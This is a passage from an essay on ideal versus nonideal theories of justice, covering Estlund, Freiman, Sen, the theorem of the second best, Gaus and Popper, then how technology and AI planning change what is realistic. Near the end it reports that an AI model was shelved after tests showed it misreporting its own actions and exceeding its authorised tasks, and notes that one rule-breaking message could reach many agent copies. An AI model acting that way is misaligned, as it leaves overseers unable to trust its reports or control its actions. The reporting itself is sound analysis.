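Estlund's analysis also affects the first premise of the argument from inclusion, that one standard ranks all the versions. He argues that we cannot use a standard to condemn the conditions it needs in order to apply. If justice applies only where people are at odds, we cannot call a society unjust because its members are at odds, or call Rawls's association of saints more just than ours. An opponent who ranks societies only by their justice could therefore say that the saints' society and ours are not on the same scale. This objection works only for societies without conflict of aims or beliefs. Even then, a wider standard such as Hume's, which includes friendship and plenty, can rank both societies.

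### Saints in government and sinners in the market

Christopher Freiman, in *Unequivocal Justice* (2017), argues that philosophers who follow Rawls overlook how little perfect people need the state. "A perfect state is a pointless state," he writes in a passage on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. The state would not need to tax Rich if he gave 40 per cent of his income to the poor, or cap Mimi's emissions if she bought a hybrid car instead of a Hummer. The state is necessary because people like Rich and Mimi don't do these things voluntarily, but people like them also vote and hold office.

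This objection to Rawls is too quick. According to the Mises Institute's review of *Unequivocal Justice*, Freiman is examining Rawls's assumption of strict compliance. But Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure, so Rich can comply with them, and vote for a just tax, without giving away 40 per cent before the law requires it. The state therefore still has work to do under full compliance. It would have less to do if people were morally perfect, though even they might want a common rule about how much each should pay, as the villagers with the clinic did.

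Freiman's other charge is more serious. In a review of Freiman's *Unequivocal Justice* for Notre Dame, Andrew I. Cohen explains what Freiman calls a "self-obviating idealization". On his account, philosophers assume some injustice that makes a strong redistributive state necessary, then ignore what the same injustice would do to the state. The state they describe is only partly ideal, because they assume that people behave justly in government but not in the market.

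Freiman illustrates the problem with a Twin Rawls, who shares Rawls's principles but assumes that traders care about justice while politicians are viciously selfish. Twin Rawls concludes that a just society must have little or no state. This is unconvincing, and Freiman thinks the usual argument for the state is unconvincing for the same reason. The parallel is good if the difference in motives is merely an assumption.

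But something may cause people to act more justly in politics than in markets. Rawls's defence is that self-interest in markets tends to benefit everyone, whereas nothing similar happens in politics, so political actors need a commitment to justice. This shows that good officials would be useful, but not that there would be any. Andrew Cohen suggests a better defence, which is that people need referees and can design institutions that select upright ones, punish corruption severely and teach everyone to expect fairness. For instance, a judge on a fixed salary earns the same whoever wins, while a shopkeeper earns more by overcharging, so the same woman could be fairer as a judge than as a shopkeeper without becoming a better person.

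Cohen expects Freiman to reply that the people who choose and supervise the referees have the same vices as everyone else. Politics also tends to spread costs thinly and concentrate benefits. Suppose a subsidy costs each of 10 million taxpayers $1 and gives each of 1,000 firms $10,000. The firms will lobby for it, but hardly anyone will campaign to save $1. This is a real problem, but it affects Freiman's alternative too. Cohen points out that a free market also needs ways to settle disputes and stop people from imposing their will on each other, and private arbitrators can take bribes too.

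A defender of a redistributive state could answer Freiman by assuming that officials and traders have the same faults and showing that the state still improves on the market. Her argument would be even more convincing if she assumed that officials were worse than traders, because the state would then do better despite the less favorable assumption. A defender of free markets could do the reverse. Freiman only sketches the case for markets, and Cohen thinks much depends on empirical details.

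### Goods that depend on imperfection

Some valuable things seem impossible in a perfect society. Rawls, in a remark that Estlund cites, says there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb. But the threat need not come from bad people. A lifeboat crew in a society of saints would still go out in storms. Courage would be unnecessary only if people were perfectly safe, which depends on their circumstances rather than their motives.

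Achievement against resistance is similar. Morally perfect people would still find mountains hard to climb and mathematical problems hard to solve. Some achievements, such as the campaign to end the slave trade, do depend on there being human wrongdoing to overcome. We admire the campaigners greatly, but nobody thinks it would be worth bringing back the slave trade to give others the same opportunity.

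Tolerance requires something to put up with, and flawless people would have that if Estlund is right that they can disagree about facts and doctrines. A devout family and an atheist family could live next door, each convinced that the other was badly mistaken, without either being at fault. Flawless people would not have to tolerate spite from their neighbours, but this seems no loss.

Forgiveness is the clearest example, because it requires someone to have done wrong. People in a perfect society could excuse accidents, but they would have no wrongs to forgive. If forgiveness is good only as a remedy, a society that doesn't need it has lost nothing. If it is also good in itself, it has to be good enough to make up for the wrong. If a betrayal between friends is worth −10 and the forgiveness that follows is worth 4, the friends are still 6 worse off than if there had been no betrayal. For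 the flawed friendship to be better, the forgiveness would have to be worth more than 10, and then betraying a friend might benefit him. This is absurd enough to suggest that forgiveness is mostly a remedy.

### The cost of making people perfect

Making people perfect might take away their freedom. Suppose a government makes everyone kind by putting a drug in the water. Under arrangement X, perfect people raise the value of society from 70 to 95, but if the loss of freedom lowers it by 30, the drugged society is worth only 65, which is less than realistic X. However, the drugged society is not the fully ideal version of X, because a society whose people became just as kind through their own efforts, and so kept their freedom, is conceivable even if nobody knows how to bring it about.

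A deeper worry is that free people must be able to do wrong. Perfect people could meet this condition, because someone who will never do a thing may still be able to do it. Estlund's example is dancing like a chicken during a lecture. But someone might think that freedom also requires a real chance of choosing badly, which is hard to combine with perfection. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing a serious wrong in a given year, there would be about 1,000 such wrongs a year, and a year without any would be practically impossible.

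Diversity is less of a problem, because flawless people need not share Rawls's single religious end. They could include monks, comedians and rival chess players. The only people missing would be those whose way of life depends on a fault, such as a tycoon who lives to ruin his competitors. If variety is valuable for its own sake, their absence would be a small loss.

### Is the answer true by definition?

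Defenders of the full ideal can reply to all these examples that if a supposedly perfect society is worse for lacking forgiveness or freedom, it was never fully ideal.

If "fully ideal" means the best of all conceivable versions, this reply is true by definition and doesn't help us identify that version. The argument from inclusion leaves open the possibility that the best society contains thieves whose victims forgive them. Someone who prefers a flawed society can still use the argument by naming the good that the perfect society lacks and asking whether a better version could include it, as it could include the lifeboat crew.

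If a full utopia is defined as a society of morally flawless people, whether it ranks highest is a substantive question, and the answer could be no. The value of forgiveness seems too weak a reason to rank a partly ideal society higher, and courage and tolerance don't require moral faults. Freedom is the strongest reason, for someone who thinks it requires a real chance of wrongdoing. She can consistently prefer the partly ideal society, but she would have to believe that this chance is worth about 1,000 serious wrongs a year in a country of a million people, including to the people who suffer them.

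## Should we aim at the best society we can describe?

The best society may be a bad target if people cannot reach it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen goes further and thinks that reformers can decide what to do without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like.

### Sen's mountains and Simmons's journey

To choose between two policies, we need to know which is better. Sen sees "no analytical connection" between comparing two options and identifying the best one of all, in a passage from *The Idea of Justice* (2009) quoted by La Vie des idées. He draws an analogy with mountains. We can establish that Kilimanjaro is higher than Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. Likewise, people could see that abolishing slavery would make their country more just without first agreeing on what perfect justice requires.

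Slavery is an easy case, though. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) agrees with Sen that philosophers spend too much time on perfect justice, but objects that he generalises from blatant injustices to complicated cases, such as choosing between two types of welfare state. Suppose one country pays parents to stay at home with young children, and another spends the same amount on nurseries. To say which is more just, we need a view about how men and women should share the work of raising children, and about how much that matters compared with poverty. But someone can have such a view without being able to describe a society that satisfies it perfectly. The objection therefore shows that hard comparisons need principles, but not that they need a description of the best society.

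A. John Simmons, an American philosopher who defends Rawls's approach, has a different worry. According to Laurence, Simmons and Ingrid Robeyns think pursuing justice is more like travelling to a destination than comparing heights. A climber who wants to reach the highest summit but just walks uphill from wherever she is may end up on a foothill and have to come down again.

A city can lose the chance of a large improvement by making a small one first. Suppose its transport is worth 40 now, a ring road would raise this to 50, and a tram network would raise it to 80. If the city builds the ring road first, suburbs will spread out along it, and trams will then have too few passengers at each stop to raise the value above 55. So a city that might one day build trams should probably not build the road, even though the road would be an improvement.

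Simmons is right that a series of improvements can lead away from a better result. But the planners can discover this by comparing two courses of action over thirty years, and Sen's argument doesn't limit them to comparing next steps. They need to know about trams to do this, but they don't need to know about the perfect city, where perhaps everyone lives close enough to walk to work. The political theorist David Wiens makes a similar argument. According to Laurence, Wiens thinks we should find the best feasible state by comparing feasible states with one another, and pursue it whether or not it is a just society.

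### The theorem of the second best

When an ideal society is out of reach, trying to get as close to it as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956. An economy must meet certain conditions to produce the best overall result, and they proved that if a government cannot meet one of them, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy and may make things worse.

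Suppose that an ideal society has to meet three conditions, and that its value depends on how many it meets. The values are invented.

| Conditions met | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One | 30 |
| Two | 35 |
| All three | 100 |

If one of the conditions is impossible, the best choice is to meet none of them, even though a society that meets two looks more like the ideal. Reformers who met the conditions one at a time would make society worse with the first, and after the second it would still be worse than when they started.

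For example, suppose a single firm makes all the paint in a region. It can sell Q tonnes a week at a price of 100 − Q per tonne. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 30 worth of damage to a river. Two conditions of the best outcome are missing, since the firm has no competitors and pays nothing for the damage. For each case, the table gives the weekly output and the paint's value to buyers minus the costs of production and damage.

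| | Makers don't pay for the damage | Makers pay for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| **One firm** | 40 tonnes, net value 1,200 | 25 tonnes, net value 938 |
| **Many competing firms** | 80 tonnes, net value 800 | 50 tonnes, net value 1,250 |

Breaking up the monopoly without charging for the damage loses 400, because the monopolist's high price was keeping pollution down. Charging for the damage without breaking up the monopoly also does harm, because the firm was already making too little paint. Only the two reforms together are an improvement. If the river flows into another country and the government cannot charge for the damage, it should leave the monopoly alone.

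Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) draws the general lesson that the effect of any one policy change on a community's welfare depends on the context in which it happens. The paper criticises the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues that governments should often meet the conditions of the ideal one at a time anyway. Ng reasons, roughly, that an official who doesn't know which way to depart from a rule does best to keep to it. This is sensible advice for someone who knows nothing about how the conditions interact, but a paint factory's regulator knows that more output means more pollution.

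### Does the theorem apply outside economics?

Philosophers usually explain the theorem with everyday examples, two of which Wiens quotes. In Sen's, a person prefers red wine to white, but prefers either to a mixture of the two. In Robert Goodin's, someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce might prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the ideal car's three features. These are rather easy cases, because nobody thinks that being silver makes a Ford almost as good as a Rolls-Royce. Many philosophers have concluded that the theorem matters only for superficial features such as institutions, and not for principles of freedom or equality.

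Wiens (2019) disagrees in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. He points out that Lipsey and Lancaster's proof applies to maximising anything that depends on several quantities, whether tonnes of paint or amounts of freedom. The proof also covers gradual changes, where getting closer to the ideal is much more tempting than it is with cars.

To show how the theorem applies to principles, Wiens gives a society scores between 0 and 1 for freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), and multiplies them to get its overall value. He assumes that people cannot have all three in full, because f = 1 − e²s². The ideal society then has a freedom score of about 0.67, and equality and security scores of about 0.76 each. Its balance between freedom and security is f/s = 2se², and its balance between freedom and equality is f/e = 2es². Wiens then supposes that something forces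 the first ratio to be twice what its formula prescribes. The best remaining society has a freedom score of 0.8, and it also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality. He concludes that people should give up the second balance even though nothing prevents them from keeping it.

This example does not support his conclusion. Both formulas reduce to f = 2e²s², so they are the same condition, and a society that misses one must miss the other. This flaw in the example does not affect the theorem. In the paint example, by contrast, the government could meet the remaining condition, and would do harm by meeting it.

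Wiens is more convincing about the theorem's limits. The theorem applies only when something prevents the right balance between two goods, not when a single good is capped, though political theorists often write as if any failure to achieve the ideal were enough to make approximating it risky. If Wiens's society cannot raise equality above 0.6, it should raise security to about 0.96 and leave freedom where it was, roughly as one would expect. So the theorem does not imply that unmet conditions usually interact as badly as they do in the example with three conditions. To find out whether they do, one has to study the conditions themselves.

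A blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, limits the theorem further. The theorem applies where the value of one thing depends on how much there is of another, but the post doubts this holds for things that are good in themselves. If each basic good adds value independently of the others, and more of it is always better, then the best society we can achieve is also the closest to the ideal in terms of those goods. This may be right, although freedom seems to be worth less to people who are afraid to leave the house. But if closeness to the ideal is measured by how much good a society contains, the advice to get as close as possible means little more than "do as well as you can", which people can follow without a description of the ideal.

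In an earlier paper, *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens concludes that the theorem does not refute the view that reformers should aim at the institutions of an ideally just society. But it does require people who hold this view to study causes and compare outcomes, which philosophers have usually left to others. The regulator, for example, can't say whether competition is a step forward until she knows what it would do to the river.

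### Gaus's landscape

Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, combined these difficulties in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagines possible societies as points on a landscape. The more alike two societies' institutions are, the closer together they lie, and the height of each point represents how just that society is. Because institutions interact, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks and valleys, and a small change in the laws can make a society much more or less just.

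On a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, every step uphill leads towards the top, so Sen is right that nobody needs to know where the top is. If the landscape is extremely rugged, a society's justice is unrelated to that of its neighbours, and moving closer to the ideal may not make it more just. The ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes, and only if we know roughly where it is. Gaus thinks we rarely do. We have reliable knowledge only of societies much like our own, which he calls our neighbourhood, because we have never observed how institutions very different from ours work together.

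The following invented figures describe a society eight steps from its ideal. A negative number means a step in the opposite direction.

| Steps towards the ideal | −2 | −1 | 0 (now) | 1 | 2 | 8 (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated justice** | 62 | 56 | 50 | 45 | 48 | 100 |
| **Possible error, up or down** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50 |

The society would reach at least 58 if it moved two steps away from the ideal, but at most 52 if it moved two steps towards it. People who went all the way to their ideal might find it no better than the society they had left behind. Gaus calls this dilemma "the Choice". Those who always choose the ideal give up one sure gain after another, perhaps for generations, which is the tyranny in his title. He prefers an open society in which groups with different ideas of justice explore different parts of the landscape and learn from each other.

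The model overstates how certain local gains are. Even a small, local reform can backfire: when day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who arrived late, lateness roughly doubled. Gaus could reply that we can discover a mistake of this kind within weeks, whereas a mistake about a society very different from ours might take decades to discover. Being able to find mistakes sooner is a better reason to prefer local reform than confidence that it will work.

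Defenders of ideals also argue that we can know something about societies outside the neighbourhood of our own. Laurence describes the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's studies of "real utopias", small or local experiments that might become alternatives to capitalist institutions if people adopted them widely. For example, a cooperative owned by its 200 workers provides some evidence about an economy of cooperatives. This evidence is much better than none, but it is limited because the workers chose to join and may be unusually cooperative, and because the cooperative can rely on the ordinary firms around it for its suppliers and prices.

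Gilabert adds that the set of feasible societies is not fixed. He thinks people can have what he calls dynamic duties to change their circumstances so that something impossible now becomes possible later. A country with no trained judges cannot have fair courts this year, but it can open a law school. People need some idea of what they want to know which possibilities to create, although in this example the idea of a fair court is enough.

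Laurence thinks that people can already realise an ideal in part. If just conditions of work include workplace democracy, strikers who win concessions from their employer have gained some of the say over their work that the ideal would give them. The second-best problem can arise here too, because a little influence for workers might be worse than none if, for instance, it let those with secure jobs keep everyone else out.

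The most common reply is that an ideal need only be provisional, to be revised as people learn more. That makes it easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to sacrifice. If the society in the table expects to revise its ideal several times, it has little reason to pass up 62 now for its current guess. A society can reasonably use a provisional ideal to choose between two reforms that are otherwise about equally good, or to justify a small loss, but it needs a much stronger case to accept a large and certain loss.

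### Popper's warning

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic warning against planning for a perfect society. He called such planning "utopian engineering", which meant settling the ultimate aim, drawing up a blueprint for the whole of society, and only then deciding what to do.

Popper thought that trying to build an ideal society would go wrong even with well-meaning planners. Rebuilding a whole society takes longer than a lifetime, and the planners' successors may want something else, so the sacrifices already made could turn out to have led in the wrong direction. The plan also requires a few people to have great power. Since it will inconvenience many others, the planners have to ignore a lot of complaints, and they will find it hard to tell complaints about the inconvenience from reports that the plan is failing. And if they change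 everything at once, they cannot tell which change caused which result.

Popper was also worried about violence. He did not believe there was a rational way to settle disagreements about the ultimate aim, so he expected people with rival blueprints to end up using force. They are more likely to agree about present evils such as hunger and unemployment. He therefore recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means looking for the worst evils and reforming one institution at a time to reduce them. His examples include unemployment insurance and arbitration courts. If such a reform fails, it does limited damage and a government can correct it.

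Popper's argument about complaints seems to be the strongest of these, because it applies even if the planners are right about what the best society is. His argument about violence is weaker. People who agree that unemployment is bad may still disagree bitterly about whether to cut wages or raise public spending. They usually settle this by voting, and they could settle disagreements about ideals the same way.

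Some reforms are also hard to make in pieces. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, it moved everyone over on the same morning, because moving a tenth of the drivers first would have caused crashes. And reformers who change one thing at a time, and reverse every change that makes matters worse, would stay at 40 in the example with three conditions, although 100 is available. The theorem of the second best is therefore a problem for piecemeal reformers as well as for people who try to approximate the ideal. Popper can answer part of this objection, because he did not require every reform to be small. He even allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have a blueprint of an ideal society in mind, but he opposed using it to choose the next step.

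A more recent approach also starts from evils. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares a society to a patient who sees a doctor because something hurts. According to Laurence, she wants philosophers to diagnose what causes an injustice and then propose a treatment, which people test in practice. Tommie Shelby, who writes about racial injustice in the United States, objects that this is too narrow. Suppose social scientists trace some of the disadvantages of a poor black neighbourhood to the behaviour of its residents. A policy that penalises the behaviour might work, but whether it is justified depends on what the residents owe to a society that treats them unjustly, and judging that requires a view about justice in the society as a whole. Shelby's objection limits which treatments we may use, but it does not make the perfectly just society a goal.

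### A choice between two aims

Gaus and Popper both think that the full ideal is usually a bad bet. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that a government has to choose between aiming at the full ideal and aiming at a realistic utopia, and that these are its prospects:

| Aim | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
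| Full ideal | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| Realistic utopia | 0.6 | 70 | 30 | 54 |

The expected value of each aim is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. It is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 for the full ideal and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 for the realistic utopia. The full ideal would be the better aim if both attempts were certain to succeed, but at these odds it is much worse.

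To make this calculation, the government has to know how much better one society is than another, not only which is better. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that people could make practical choices with a theory that only ranked the alternatives from less just to more just, and adds that they could then pursue "expected justice". But a ranking alone would not tell this government what to do. If the ideal were worth 500 instead of 100, the four outcomes would be in the same order, and yet the full ideal would be the better aim, by 59 to 54.

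The choice does not require precise probabilities. The full ideal is the better aim only if its chance of success is above about 0.49, so someone who puts the chance at 0.02 should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 0.4. The value of failure matters just as much. With a 0.1 chance of success, the full ideal would be the better aim if failure were worth more than about 49, for instance because the attempt left good schools and courts behind. Two people may therefore disagree about how high to aim only because they disagree about what a failed attempt would leave behind.

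There may also be a local reform that is certain to yield 55, which would beat both aims. Gaus does not want people to give up this kind of sure gain.

The calculation so far assumes that the government chooses once and then waits for the result, but in practice it would learn along the way. Suppose it could always tell that the ideal was going to fail before any damage was done, and could then switch to the realistic utopia. It would have a 0.1 chance of 100 and a 0.9 chance of 54, for an expected value of 58.6. Trying for the ideal first would then be the better plan, provided that switching lost less than about 5 points. But if the government noticed only some of the failures in time, it would have to notice almost nine in ten for the plan to be worthwhile, even if switching lost nothing. Popper's argument about complaints is a reason to doubt that a government devoted to an ideal would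 notice that many.

Learning helps little if people cannot change course. A law that expires after five years unless parliament renews it is much easier to abandon than a constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment. Suppose that the present society is worth 50 and that people could restore it within five years of any failure. Averaged over fifty years, a failed attempt at the ideal would then be worth 46 instead of 10, and a failed attempt at the realistic utopia 48 instead of 30. The expected values become 51.4 and 61.2, so the realistic utopia's lead falls from 35 points to about 10. Aiming high becomes less reckless as failures become easier to undo. Some writers go further and leave the final destination open, for example by proposing protopia (steady improvement) or viatopia (an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future).

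The calculation also leaves out who bears the failures. An average of 10 could mean that everyone has 10, or that one person in ten has 100 and the rest have nothing, and the people who chose the aim are more likely than others to be in the lucky tenth. Timing matters too. Popper objected to asking one generation to suffer for the happiness of later ones, and the present generation may well bear the losses without living to see the gains.

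It also matters whether people have agreed to take the risk. Fifty households that sell their homes to found a commune are taking a risk that it would be wrong for a government to impose on a whole country, even if the odds were the same. The adults in the commune chose the risk and can leave if it fails, whereas most citizens of a country would not have chosen it and could not leave. This is a reason to let people who believe in an ideal try it among themselves first, although their children will not have chosen it either.

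## What does advanced technology change about what is realistic?

In 1750, a society without smallpox was a utopian idea. By 1980, the whole world was free of it. Governments had cooperated on vaccination to achieve this, without people having to become any kinder. Technology had changed what a realistic utopia could include. Rawls takes ordinary human psychology and moderate scarcity as given. Most other proposals also assume that human bodies will stay much the same, that nobody can know everything an economy needs, and that people do most of the work. Advanced technology might change any of these facts, but some would be much harder to change than others.

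### Sand's defence of technological utopias

Stories about radical technology can be useful even if nobody should believe them. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, lists scarcity, mortality, limited altruism, limited knowledge and reasonable disagreement among the things that theorists of justice treat as permanent, often without saying so. A story in which one of them disappears makes readers ask whether it is permanent, and what justice would require without it. His main examples are virtual reality, computerised communication and transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. His defence extends only to studying the better visions, not to trying to bring them about.

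Critics call these visions elitist. The historian Howard Segal accuses today's technological visionaries of caring mainly about getting rich. Sand answers that an entrepreneur can want money and still sincerely believe her product will help the world, and that people with modest plans can be selfish too. He finds it harder to dismiss the worry about who creates the visions. The best-known transhumanists are mostly white, able-bodied, affluent men, and scholars who discuss their ideas bring them more attention. Sand concedes this danger but wants to judge a vision's content separately from who proposed it. That works in academic discussion, but less well when a company or government adopts the vision as a target future, because the people who choose the target also choose which facts to try to change. Wheelchair users, for example, might want to remove stairs before anyone tries to redesign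 legs.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks such visions are a distraction. In a 2007 article on nanotechnology, he objected that ethicists were treating remote possibilities as forecasts and giving them scarce attention that present technologies needed. Sand replies that somebody has to examine a scenario before anyone can call it remote, and that people sensibly save and buy insurance for uncertain futures. He also thinks we can read these stories without treating them as predictions, just as we don't read a crime novel as a court document.

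But a story that isn't meant to predict what will be possible cannot show that a supposedly fixed fact will change. It can show that a theory of justice depends on scarcity, but we need evidence from engineers and economists on whether scarcity will end. Nordmann also objects that speculative ethicists change one fact and leave the rest of the world as it is. Sand responds that everyone who judges a hypothetical situation does this. He is right, but doing so is riskier when many other things depend on the changed fact. If people lived for 300 years, for example, appointing judges for life or leaving property to one's children would have very different effects.

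Other critics say that technological utopians ignore society. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, remarks that if illiteracy were only a shortage of information, the best policy might be to build more libraries. Sand points out that political remedies haven't ended unequal education either. He argues that anyone who doubts technology because of its failures should also doubt politics because of slavery and colonialism, and he thinks the two are too intertwined for either to come first. But the failures of politics don't show that technology can succeed without it. A reading app won't help a girl whose parents keep her at home to fetch water. A village pump might get her to school without changing her parents' minds, but someone has to pay for the pump, repair it and stop one family from taking it over.

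### Scarcity, talent and ways of life

Sand reconsiders Amartya Sen's story about three children who each have a claim to one flute. One child plays best, another made the flute, and the third is the worst off. Sen uses the case to show that reasonable principles can conflict. A technological utopian asks why there is only one flute, since a factory could make two more, or the children could take turns with a timer. Neither solution shows which principle is right, but both make the answer matter less. Some people would still object, for instance because they think it unfair that the child who worked to make her flute has no more than the others.

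Copying a film or a song already costs almost nothing. In a passage that Sand quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that good enough virtual reality would let people copy houses and islands too, and that this could eliminate much distributive injustice. Sand mentions one psychological obstacle: the value people place on a house seems to depend on the size of their neighbours' houses. If every house on a street doubles in size, the family with the smallest house still has the smallest. Some things also can't be copied. The owner of a virtual palace still needs food, electricity and someone to look after her when she is ill. Technology is therefore more likely to end the scarcity of some goods than scarcity in general, and people would still compete for land, status, other people's time and control of the machines.

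Theorists also take talent as fixed. The philosopher Thomas Nagel says that nothing can be done to equalise natural abilities, and that a society cannot reward effort without also rewarding talent. Some transhumanists want to reduce the differences in ability. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2003 that genetic engineering might help the worst-off first, because scientists understood many single-gene diseases much better than the numerous genes that affect intelligence. This is plausible for single-gene diseases, but the geneticist Adam Rutherford doubts that genetic interventions will do much about complex traits.

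Bostrom's examples of the genetically worst-off include people with Down's syndrome. Sand notes that many readers find the example appalling, since people with the condition can live flourishing lives. Critics of transhumanism would rather change buildings, schools and jobs to suit different bodies and minds. Sand takes no side. It seems sensible to ask in each case how much of the disadvantage comes from the surroundings. A ramp solves much of the problem that stairs pose for a wheelchair user, but no change to a building would help a baby with Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills within a few years.

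Virtual reality might also help people who disagree about how to live. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, described utopia as a framework in which people freely join, leave and found communities of different kinds. A nudist and a puritan who can't both have their way in one town could each have a virtual town. Leaving would also be much easier than leaving a real commune in which one had invested one's savings. But Nozick's framework requires people to be completely free to move and communities to leave each other alone, and Sand considers this combination highly unrealistic. The residents' bodies would remain in places with ordinary laws, and whoever owned the servers could switch a town off, so people would still need a common authority to protect them.

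### Could AI planning be Cohen's missing technology?

Cohen thought that socialism's main obstacle might also be technological, in a broad sense. He distinguished the limits of human nature from those of social technology, and the London Review of Books quotes his conclusion that the main problem is "our lack of a suitable organisational technology". In his view, markets get useful results from low motives. Nobody has yet found a way to do as well with generosity, but he saw no reason to think nobody ever would.

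AI planning is an obvious candidate, but it would have to answer Hayek's objection that the knowledge planners need is scattered among many people. For example, a baker knows which of her customers will accept rye bread when the wheat runs out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens this objection in two ways. It can turn unwritten local knowledge into a form that others can use, and it lets a central office process far more information. In their model, as the economist Avi Goldfarb explains in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, headquarters no longer needs to leave decisions to the local people who know the facts. If the baker's sales and messages are on record, a planning system could learn which customers will accept rye.

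Hayek also wrote that some knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. This goes too far for knowledge that nobody has written down yet, because AI systems can often infer it from behaviour. The conclusion is more convincing for preferences that people form only when they have to choose. The baker may not know how much flour she would give up for a new oven until someone offers her the trade.

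A computer experiment gives only limited support to planning. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulated planner did better than firms that followed two simple rules of thumb. The planner covered every sector, kept track of inputs and outputs, put essential goods first and had built-in protections for rights. The paper concludes that the result doesn't refute the knowledge problem, because the labels "planner" and "market" each cover many design choices. The comparison therefore breaks the like-with-like rule, but it weakens the argument that planning is impossible merely because the calculations are too large.

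AI could also help with one of Joshi's problems for perfect people. In his example, steel customers honestly rated every order as urgent because they knew only their own needs. An AI system could ask all of them the same detailed questions, such as how many homes would go without heating if the steel arrived a month late, and compare the answers. This makes planning among perfect people look less hopeless than Joshi claims.

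Ordinary people might lie to a planner about what they need, though. A builder who needs 10 tonnes of steel and expects the planner to halve every request will ask for 20. In a market she would have to pay for the extra steel, which discourages her from exaggerating. A planner could instead inspect her site and read her records, but it would have to watch her closely. The planner would therefore work best for people who were already as honest as Cohen's campers.

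AI may also concentrate power, which is a further difficulty for Cohen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They think some choices and conditions can still favour decentralisation, but warn that centralising economic power can centralise political power too. Cohen's campers control their equipment together, whereas whoever sets the planner's goals would have great power over everyone else. Citizens could vote on the goals, but they would also need to check that the system was pursuing them. An organisational technology that suited Cohen would need a way to hold the planner to account, which more computing power does not provide.

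### Compliance by design

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could change another supposedly fixed fact, the psychology of workers. Human surgeons may refuse extra operations unless the hospital pays them more. An AI system that performs surgery does not need a salary, although its owner may charge a high price. Rawls had to predict that people with a just upbringing would follow just rules. Developers can train an agent to follow rules and test it before release, so full compliance looks like something to design rather than assume.

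OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that this is difficult. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

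Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. An agent that always looks for another way past an obstacle will sometimes use one that it isn't permitted to. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI had not yet found the cause when it announced its decision.

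Developers therefore shape an agent's dispositions by rewarding some behaviour and then finding out what else they have encouraged, rather than by choosing each disposition separately. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and then train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour. This may well work, and the discovery of the problem before release counts in favour of testing. But OpenAI had also written that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A target future that relies on perfectly compliant AI workers is still idealised, even if it assumes nothing unusual about human beings.

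The same rate of compliance can also have different consequences for people and machines. If one human clerk in a thousand would accept a bribe, a criminal has to find her, but if an office uses a thousand copies of one agent, a criminal with a message that gets it to break the rules can send that message to every copy. Misreporting makes this worse, because supervisors cannot correct violations they don't know about.

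Even a perfectly obedient AI system can cause harm if its operator's goals conflict with everyone else's, as Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment*. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system treats this as engagement, the company that runs it counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step may follow its instructions perfectly while the user ends up scrolling compulsively. Ellen Meiksins Wood's objection to Cohen applies here too. Competition would still push a firm to cut costs if AI agents that want nothing for themselves replaced its greedy managers.

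For this reason, Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something and distinguish lasting values from fads and addictions. These models could help a company that wanted to serve its platform's users better, but a company that made money from compulsive scrolling would have little reason to use them. Better descriptions of what people value would therefore also require different incentives or regulation. Edelman and colleagues list democratic regulation among the applications of thick models, but say the models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

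### Rules for populations of AI agents

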